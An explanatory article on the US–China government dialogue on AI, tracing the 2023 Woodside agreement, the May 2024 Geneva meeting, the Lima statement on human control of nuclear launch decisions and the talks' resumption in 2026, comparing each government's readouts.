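# The US–China intergovernmental dialogue on AI

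## What the dialogue is and how it was agreed, to April 2024

The US–China intergovernmental dialogue on AI is the official channel through which the two governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open it, and officials met once under that agreement, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A planned second round never took place. Talks resumed only in September 2026, under different officials and as part of the regular US–China trade negotiations.

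During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to establish the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as it is named in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with a further exchange due in November. They also agreed to create a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Xi and President Donald Trump then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked both countries to keep AI under human control, without mentioning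 the military. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counted AI chips and export controls (rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it) among the big disputes still open. As of early December 2026, the leaders expect to meet again in the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What official talks can and cannot do

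In a dialogue of this kind, officials explain how their governments see a problem, question each other about it and sometimes draft text that their leaders can later adopt. They also learn whom to call, but they do not make rules. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), which announced the Geneva meeting, said the two governments would "exchange views", and the Chinese list of September 2026 uses the same phrase for the new talks. Neither announcement requires a company or an army to change what it does, or sets a penalty for a government that stops attending. This makes such talks easy to agree on, but it also means they can lapse without either government publicly breaking a promise.

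The Geneva dialogue and its 2026 successor are both Track 1, the diplomatic term for talks between governments. Track 2 meetings bring together scholars, former officials and sometimes company researchers, who speak only for themselves. A retired general at a Track 2 meeting can propose an idea his government has not approved without committing anyone to it, but he cannot instruct a ministry or promise that someone in the capital will answer the phone during a crisis.

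Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes of a meeting. Unlike a joint statement, a readout does not need the other government's approval, so its drafters can leave out what the other side said or present their own president's request as a shared conclusion. Biden and Xi issued no joint statement when they agreed to the AI talks in 2023, as Good Morning America noted at the time, so the record consists of two separate readouts.

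The two governments' readouts can differ even on what the dialogue is called, as they did in 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or "SI". This is Trump's preferred term for the technology as a whole and does not mean machines that surpass humans. The White House accordingly calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement about names, so a reader with only the American document would believe that the Chinese government had adopted the new term. As a working rule, a point in both readouts is probably agreed, while a point in only one is that government's account, which may still be true.

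### The offices on each side

The National Security Council (NSC) and the State Department ran the American side of the Geneva dialogue. The NSC is the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy for the president, and the State Department conducts diplomacy. Watson named Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, State's acting envoy for critical and emerging technologies, as joint heads of the delegation. The Treasury, the finance ministry, did not have a leading role in 2024. It has one now because Bessent leads the trade consultations with China and, as Berkowitz reported, concentrated on creating the incident channel during the weekend of talks before the September 2026 summit.

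The Commerce Department writes and enforces the export controls. It does not lead the dialogue, but its decisions affect it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. AsiaOne reported that after the meeting he played them down and said all officials were following Trump's instructions.

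The Chinese foreign ministry was the natural counterpart of the NSC and State. Its head, Wang Yi, also directs the office of the Communist Party's central commission for foreign affairs, which ranks above the ministry. Wang dealt with Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in that party role. The commerce ministry handles trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, disclosed in September 2026 that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultations. The Geneva talks had taken place earlier, outside those consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who ranks above the commerce ministry, leads for China on all economic and trade matters with the United States and is Bessent's counterpart.

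In 2023 the two governments treated AI safety and trade restrictions as separate subjects, at least on paper. Wang Yi's summary of the November summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), lists the AI talks under "global governance", next to climate change, and export control under regular consultations on commerce and finance. The American readout also has a separate entry for consultations on export control enforcement. Since September 2026 the same officials have negotiated tariffs and overseen the AI talks, so this separation has largely ended.

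### What each government wanted in 2023

Relations had been very poor. The two militaries had stopped speaking at senior level, and in February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Through the summer and autumn, the Biden administration tried to restore contacts. It meant to pursue the rivalry but hoped to keep it from turning into a conflict.

In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), Biden presented the AI talks as the third result of his meeting with Xi, after cooperation against the fentanyl trade and the return of direct military contacts. He said experts from the two countries would discuss "risk and safety issues" and work out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable", but he did not say which uses of AI he had in mind. The Bangkok Post's *US-China to discuss arms control and artificial intelligence*,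 written in the weeks before the Geneva meeting, gives a more definite aim. It describes the meeting as the first, tentative arms control talks about AI, held after a year of preparation, and gives the command and control of nuclear arsenals as an example of a use that the two countries might ban. It also describes China's agreement to come as somewhat surprising, since China refused to discuss limits on the nuclear arsenals themselves. The American readout of November 2023 does not connect AI with nuclear weapons, so the article is better evidence of what American officials hoped for by May 2024 than of what Biden had put to Xi.

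Chinese aims are harder to establish because the public record is mostly official statements, which set out positions rather than motives. The statements do show that China classified AI differently from the United States. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi names AI and climate change as emerging areas of common interest to the two countries, and lists AI with counternarcotics, law enforcement and science as a field for cooperation. According to the Chinese readout, Biden also offered to strengthen cooperation on AI. The American readout includes no such offer and mentions AI only as a source of risk. Chinese officials therefore seem to have wanted talks about a technology that both countries would go on developing, while the Americans wanted talks about its dangers.

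The Chinese government also treats a bilateral dialogue as one forum among several. In September 2026, a reporter asked whether the new talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

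The two governments also disagreed over AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Such calculations are most of the work of training and running an AI model. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China because it says they would strengthen the Chinese military. The Chinese government sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold back its economy.

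Both presidents raised US technology restrictions at their 2023 meeting. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and asked Biden to lift the sanctions. According to the American readout, Biden said that he would go on preventing the use of advanced US technology against American security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment". Neither readout makes the AI talks depend on the chip dispute, but analysts at the Singapore research school RSIS (2024) thought it "impossible to fully compartmentalise" a dialogue on AI from the general state of relations.

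### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, about 40 kilometres south of San Francisco. American officials call the meeting the Woodside summit, and Chinese officials call it the San Francisco summit. The AI commitment is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), in which the leaders agree that the dangers of advanced AI need attention and that the two governments should hold talks to make AI safer. The sentence doesn't give a date for the talks, list topics or name participants.

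According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, the presidents agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on counternarcotics. The readout does not use the words "risk" or "safety" in connection with AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a research institute in Washington, called the agreement on AI talks a "modest deliverable" whose form and substance the governments had not made clear, and judged the Chinese statement vaguer than the US one.

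Carnegie was right about the subject of the talks, but the Chinese documents are more definite that the two leaders had created something new. The American sentence affirms a need and mentions talks as the way to meet it, whereas Wang Yi told reporters that the presidents had "agreed to establish" government talks on AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, even gave the agreement its own two-sentence bulletin, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). If its time stamp is in Beijing time, the bulletin appeared about 45 minutes before Biden began his press conference. Chinese officials evidently thought the existence of the talks worth announcing, whatever their subject.

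The two texts therefore share only the statement that government officials would talk about AI. In November 2023, the United States described the talks as being about risk and safety. The Chinese readouts do not repeat or contradict that description.

### From Bangkok to Beijing, January to April 2024

The next documented step came ten weeks later, when Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 to follow up on the summit. The two readouts differ in the same way as before. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting* (2024) reports that the two men "discussed next steps" towards holding a dialogue on AI in the spring. *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that they agreed to hold the "first meeting" of an "inter-governmental dialogue mechanism"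 on AI that spring. The Chinese wording presents the dialogue as decided rather than still being planned, and "first meeting" and "mechanism" both imply that more meetings would follow.

The accounts agreed at least on the season, as Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* also reported progress towards a start in the spring. The Chinese version was right about the timing, since the first meeting took place in May, but its suggestion of a lasting mechanism proved less accurate.

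The Chinese readout includes a passage that is missing from the American one. In it, Wang Yi told Sullivan that national security concerns must be "legitimate and reasonable" and that no country should use them to contain another's development. The two sides also agreed, according to the Chinese readout, to discuss further the boundary between national security and ordinary economic activity. Wang Yi did not mention chips in the published text, but his complaint closely resembles the one Xi had made about export controls at Woodside. Chinese officials were thus pressing that complaint at the same meeting where they prepared the AI talks, although the readout covers the two in separate paragraphs.

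Biden and Xi spoke by telephone in early April, their first conversation since the summit, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken travelled to China from 24 to 26 April. In *Secretary Blinken’s Trip to the People’s Republic of China*, State Department spokesman Miller (2024) named AI as one of four Woodside commitments that Blinken would discuss there, along with counternarcotics, military communication and people-to-people ties. KRDO's *Blinken will travel to China to bolster relations amid global turbulence* quotes a senior State Department official who said that relations had improved from a "historic low point" a year earlier, and that Blinken also planned to repeat American concerns about Chinese support for Russia's defence industry.

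Blinken met Xi in Beijing on 26 April and told reporters afterwards that the first talks on AI would take place "in the coming weeks". The two governments would share their "respective views on the risks and safety concerns around advanced AI" and on how best to manage them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Xi and Blinken trade small nods over a large gap* reported that officials of both countries spoke of progress on the talks, and it listed them among a few "smaller, pragmatic" matters that the visit had advanced. It also reported that neither side held out much hope on the larger strategic questions.

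## The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024

The talks that Blinken had announced in Beijing took place less than three weeks later, on Tuesday 14 May, at a hotel in Geneva. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each government talked for seven hours. No press attended. The record consists of an American briefing beforehand, two readouts from the next day, and the recollections of a few people who attended.

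### What American officials said beforehand

On the Friday before the meeting, senior US officials briefed reporters by telephone and spent much of the call lowering expectations. "We're not looking to develop a joint statement," one said, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*. They also ruled out joint research. An official said American "technology protection policies", which include the export controls on chips, were "not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

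The officials named four subjects for the exchange of views: the risks of advanced AI, what each government was doing about them at home, principles of AI safety, and the role of international governance. Part of the work was to compare vocabulary. "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," an official said, as quoted by Dou in the Washington Post. The definitions matter because, as the former US diplomat Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, two governments can both call for "secure" and "controllable" AI when one means protecting users and the other means protecting its own technology sector from foreign threats. Xinhua gave a shorter agenda, according to a preview in SecurityWeek: the technological risks of AI and global governance.

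Reporters asked about particular risks and got few answers. Election interference was "not specifically on the agenda", and an official said only that each side would raise its concerns about the theft of AI technology. Officials said somewhat more about military uses. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that the delegates would discuss AI's role in military and national security affairs. The officials also said they would object to how China was deploying AI in those fields, which they believed undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

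One official told reporters that American credibility abroad would improve "if we're seen as engaging seriously with the PRC" (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China also wanted to look like a responsible power, and that it expected to gain insight and influence from such discussions.

### The two delegations

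Chhabra and Center led the American delegation. Yang Tao, director-general of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. His department manages relations with the United States and has no special responsibility for technology.

American officials had told reporters to expect people from the foreign ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's economic planning agency. The Chinese delegation turned out to be broader. The American readout, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), lists four more bodies:

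- the Ministry of Science and Technology;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the electronics, software and telecoms industries;
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which writes the country's rules for AI-generated content;
- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the body through which Wang Yi had dealt with Sullivan.

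The United States sent officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce enforces the chip controls, but in 2024 it also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, set up to test advanced models. The readout doesn't specify which part of the department was represented.

The Chinese and US readouts list the same agencies for each delegation, so attendance is one of the few things about the meeting that is not in doubt. Neither readout lists a defence ministry. Neither names anyone below the three chairs, which matters for the later argument about who was sent.

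Press reports differed on how senior the envoys were. The Associated Press called them "high-level envoys", while Breaking Defense called the American chairs "mid-tier" and noted that Center did not hold the rank of ambassador. The second description is more accurate, because none of the three chairs had the authority to relax an export control or change a nuclear policy. Any agreement on either subject would have had to come from their superiors.

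### The two readouts

The foreign ministry department that Yang heads published the Chinese readout on its WeChat account, and the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced the Chinese text with an English translation. The table shows the Chinese and American readouts side by side.

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI "risk and safety" | AI risks, global governance and other issues of concern |
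| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Benefits and risks | AI should help development in all countries, and must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to do so | AI should be "beneficial, safe, and fair"; both sides see opportunities and risks |
| International rules | Continue to build a global consensus on safe AI | The United Nations should be the "main channel" |
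| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The two readouts describe AI's benefits and risks similarly, but only in very general terms. Both governments wanted AI to be safe and to help economic development, and neither readout names a specific danger that the two delegations agreed on.

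The complaints are harder to reconcile, because each government published its own and left out the other's. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. She most likely meant the military and security deployment that officials had complained about on the Friday call, although Keaten and Chan also mention China's digital surveillance of its citizens.

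The Chinese complaint sounds harsher in some English translations than in others. Geopolitechs has "restrictions and pressure", CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website, has "restrictions and repression", and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) has "restrictions and suppression". All three translate the same Chinese phrase, so the differences don't reflect a change of position. The translation of another phrase matters more. Geopolitechs and Global Times refer to other issues of "mutual concern", but the Chinese original means issues of concern to each side separately. The Chinese wording leaves room for export controls, which the Americans had not accepted as a topic for negotiation.

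*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) argues that China wants a stronger UN role partly to keep American companies and the US government from having a decisive influence on AI rules. The position also appeals to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. American officials worked through the UN too, and China had co-sponsored a US-led resolution on AI there in March, but the Americans put more effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies to which China does not belong. The two governments therefore disagreed about where the most important decisions should be made, and a seven-hour meeting in Geneva was unlikely to change that.

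The meeting produced no joint statement or common project, and neither readout gives a date for a second round. The Chinese text calls the meeting the "first" of the intergovernmental dialogue, much as Wang Yi's readout from Bangkok had in January. The American text refers only to keeping communication open.

### The request about nuclear weapons

On 2 May, twelve days before the meeting, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons, as had France and Britain. He said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*). The Chinese defence ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

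The worry behind the request is that software could misread a radar signal or a troop movement as an attack, leading to a launch before anyone had checked. A promise of human control would leave the decision to launch with a person, though the software could still make the mistake. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI at the Center for a New American Security, calling this "a low bar to clear". The United States had made its own pledge in 2022.

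It is less clear whether Chhabra and Center repeated the request in Geneva. Asked at a briefing beforehand whether the nuclear question would have priority, a US official said he "wouldn't prejudge any specifics". He also declined to comment on how likely a joint pledge was, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons. The Japan Times, however, reported that officials from both sides had stressed a shared desire to prevent "a computer-triggered nuclear war". If so, the two delegations discussed the subject and agreed on the danger, but China did not make the promise.

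Tong Zhao had offered an explanation before the meeting, telling Han that Chinese policy experts supported keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons but that the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. China's handling of other American nuclear proposals fits this explanation. In November 2023 the United States had suggested that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that by mid-May China had given no "substantive response" and had declined a follow-up meeting. The Pentagon expected China to go from about 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030, and a government expanding its arsenal that quickly has reasons to avoid any discussion that might lead to limits.

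In February 2024 China had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty in which each would promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China already makes that promise and the United States does not, so Chinese officials could regard the American request as a minor addition to a commitment that the Americans were refusing to match. They did not respond to the request in May, but six months later Xi agreed to a statement on human control with Biden.

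### Did the two governments send the wrong people?

Critics often say that the delegations were mismatched. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* makes a similar point about the delegations' leaders. Chhabra and Center worked mainly on technology policy, while Yang's department works on relations with the United States. The article argues that, for the Chinese government, the meeting was "first and foremost about US-China relations", with AI governance second.

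The attendance lists support this description of the chairs, but not of the whole Chinese delegation. Three of the agencies that China sent deal with science, industry or the internet, and one of them, the Cyberspace Administration, had issued binding national rules on AI. The United States had no equivalent regulator to send. Even the Project Syndicate article says the meeting made room for "agencies that actually govern AI". Those agencies may have sent staff from their international offices who knew little about how AI models work, but the lists don't show whether they did.

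"Technical experts" is also a generous description of the American side, at least at the top. Center had worked as a historian for the State Department and the NSC, and later led the writing of the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to Constellation Research's *Seth Center*. He knew the AI policy debate very well, but he was not an engineer. A fairer criticism would be that American technology policy officials met a Chinese delegation led by a diplomat responsible for the whole US–China relationship.

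Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times for its article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The article does not identify the four, and their focus on American disappointment suggests that they were from the American side. However, the Chinese readout confirms that export controls came up, and Sullivan, who was not in Geneva, described the Chinese attitude similarly. He told the same newspaper that the Chinese regarded talk of "misalignment and loss of control", meaning AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape human direction, as "a bit abstract".

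Sullivan added that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The chip restrictions reinforced this suspicion. According to the Project Syndicate article, many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the American approach as disingenuous or an attempt to keep China in second place. They considered the risks distant and the damage from export controls immediate.

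Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts Chinese claims to be uninterested in the most powerful forms of AI or unaware of their risks. He thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen another path. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have called the risks theoretical partly as a bargaining position, and a delegation with more engineers would probably have done the same.

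Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution and was not at the meeting, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. "Unprepared" looks too strong, since Han's report from the day of the meeting mentions several conversations between the governments about what to discuss. But Hass is right about the expectations. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese representatives tried to reverse the tightening of technology limits and proposed joint research projects, both of which American officials had publicly ruled out the Friday before.

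This was predictable. The same difference between talking about risk and talking about development had already appeared in the Woodside readouts, and a month before Geneva the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, had described it explicitly. The delegations seem to have known this and met anyway. More engineers on the Chinese side might have made the discussion of risk better informed, but they would have had the same instructions about export controls.

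### Whether an exchange of views was enough

A more favourable view is that the meeting did what it was supposed to do. American officials had promised only an exchange of views, and one took place. Analysts at RSIS wrote a week later that both countries had "set the bar low" and that meeting at all was a positive sign after months of tension. They also thought it set a precedent for later talks. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) quotes Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies as saying that opening a channel was "ground enough" to call the meeting constructive.

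Such a meeting can also be useful to a government that wins no concessions. Two years later, former American officials argued for renewed talks on the grounds that they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In Geneva, the Americans learned the unwelcome fact that Chinese officials were not yet prepared to treat loss of control over AI as a pressing problem. The Chinese heard directly that the United States would not bargain over its chip controls.

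The problem with this defence is that the Americans had wanted more than they admitted in public. Attendees described dashed hopes, which does not fit a delegation that had come only to listen. Officials often play down a meeting so that a poor result won't look like a failure, and they may have done so in the Friday briefing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the talks "modest" and identifies the nuclear statement of November 2024 as the most significant advance. That statement came from the two presidents, and it is hard to tell how much the Geneva discussion contributed to it.

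Even on the modest view, the meeting's value depended largely on what followed, because a first comparison of definitions is useful mainly for making a second conversation easier. An American official had said before the meeting that its results would influence future rounds. On 6 June, Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that the United States wanted to continue. He suggested, as an example, that the two governments could tell each other how they were aligning frontier AI systems, the most capable of the time, with human values.

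## The second round that did not take place, June 2024 to January 2025

Fick's remarks in June did not lead to a date for new talks. The two governments next worked together on AI at the United Nations, where the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024. In March, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Both resolutions were adopted without a vote. They do not bind governments and cover only civilian uses of AI.

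Each resolution matches what its sponsor had wanted from AI diplomacy since Woodside. The American one concentrates on making AI systems safe, and the Chinese one on giving more countries access to them. Each government could support the other's text without conceding much, because neither text deals with chip controls or weapons. Officials still valued the exchange. In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan said he was proud that the Biden administration had backed the first resolution, which he described as an attempt to lay down "basic precepts" for using AI. Both governments' summaries of the November 2024 meeting between Biden and Xi mentioned the Geneva talks and the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions.

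### Sullivan in Beijing, August 2024

On his first trip to China as national security adviser, Sullivan met Wang Yi outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August and Xi the next day. An American official had told reporters that the trip was meant more to clear up misperceptions and keep competition from becoming conflict than to obtain specific results, according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*.

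The firmest official commitment to another meeting comes from the Chinese side. According to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang and Sullivan agreed on several "institutional arrangements", including a second round of the AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House readout of the same meeting does not mention a second round, only that they discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, one of which was AI safety and risk. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) uses much the same wording.

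Sullivan was more specific on 29 August. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), he listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects of his 14 hours of meetings. As in Bangkok in January, Chinese officials described the talks as agreed, while American officials described them as something they were preparing.

The talks do not seem to have been a high priority in Washington. At the same press conference, a Chinese reporter asked what the Biden administration hoped to achieve with China before it left office in January. Sullivan named further progress against the drug trade, deeper military contacts, and the need to manage flashpoints such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. He mentioned "other issues as well" but did not name AI.

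The AI talks were apparently not the only plan from that week in August that came to nothing. Sullivan and Wang had also planned a call between Biden and Xi "in the coming weeks", but it appears never to have taken place, since the American readout of the presidents' November meeting gives 2 April as the date of their telephone call that year. They had also agreed that theatre commanders, the senior officers responsible for each country's forces in a region, would speak by video, and by November the White House listed "engagements between theater commanders" among the contacts that had resumed.

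In late September, a month after the Chinese foreign ministry had announced the second round, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, said that "more sophisticated, deeper" discussions were needed. Cookson reported the remark for the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington. Burns particularly wanted to discuss military AI, and hoped that Chinese officials would agree to meet for that purpose. Those talks would have needed different people, as neither government had listed its defence ministry among the participants in Geneva.

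### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Peru. Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier. Both governments said the presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the White House readout otherwise largely repeated the one from Woodside.

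The presidents did not sign a joint document. As at Woodside, the agreement exists only in each government's account, but this time the crucial ten words are identical in English. They do not mention AI, so a reader has to infer from the surrounding sentences that the alternative to human control is control by a machine. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made this explicit by inserting the words "instead of AI".

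The Chinese government published two accounts that morning, and they differ on what else the presidents agreed. The first, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence and a call for more international cooperation on AI. It omits two points from the American readout: that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems, and that they wanted both countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points in nearly the same terms as the American text. China had now endorsed a shared statement about AI risk, though its readouts from Woodside had avoided the word "risk".

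Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that the nuclear sentence took "more than a year of negotiation", but a month later he told PBS that it had taken "nearly a year". The Lima meeting was a year and a day after Woodside, so on either figure the negotiation began at about the time of the Woodside summit, well before Geneva. This timing fits Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), which reported that experts had said before the summit that nuclear command could become a key point of agreement, and that China was showing signs of being receptive.

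The agreement took a year, although hardly anyone opposes its content. One reason was the Chinese distrust of American proposals already seen in Geneva. Sullivan points to another, Russia, which is China's closest partner among the nuclear powers. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with the United States would expose a difference between China and Russia. China had also recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, as a reporter pointed out at Sullivan's briefing in Lima. The reporter asked what had changed, and Sullivan answered that he could not speak for Chinese decision-makers, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). When asked later whether China had moved, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

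The Geneva dialogue's contribution to the nuclear statement is uncertain. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* casts doubt on whether the Geneva talks covered the subject, which conflicts with the account in The Japan Times. Sullivan writes that the Geneva meeting "didn't produce any significant results", although the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work. He doesn't describe the nuclear statement as a result of the meeting. It seems most likely that the presidents' closest advisers negotiated the statement among themselves. If so, the most important result of the period did not require the AI dialogue to meet.

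### What the Lima statement leaves out

Before a leader decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, and planners offer a choice of weapons and targets. The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision. Either country could let AI read its early-warning data or choose targets and still keep to the statement, as long as a person gave the order. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm would be "in control" in this sense, even if faulty software had produced the alarm.

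The American pledge of 2022 is broader. The United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. That would cover at least some of the work that comes before an order, although people could still argue about which actions are critical.

Later descriptions often make the Lima statement sound stronger than it is. The text only affirms a "need" to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* has the two sides agreeing to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons", which would include communications and warning systems. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, write that the two countries agreed to limit the integration of AI into nuclear control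 systems. Sullivan himself told PBS that the countries had agreed, "as a matter of policy", never to hand the decision to an AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, is more exact. It says governments have found launch by algorithm "relatively easy to disavow" but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it. It is more concerned with how armed forces build AI into their training, doctrine and routines, which the Lima statement does not address.

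Only the sentence about developing military AI prudently covers conventional weapons, such as drones and ordinary missiles. That sentence sets no limit and does not require a human to approve an attack. This is a considerable gap, because a war between the United States and China would probably begin with conventional weapons. Sullivan worries about this too, writing that AI could shorten the time armed forces take to make decisions and so start or escalate a conflict by accident.

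The statement also has no means of verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell what software does inside another country's command centre, and neither government would let them look. Sullivan therefore calls verification of AI "more vexing" than counting warheads. The statement does not provide for even a modest substitute, such as exchanging written descriptions of how each country keeps humans involved.

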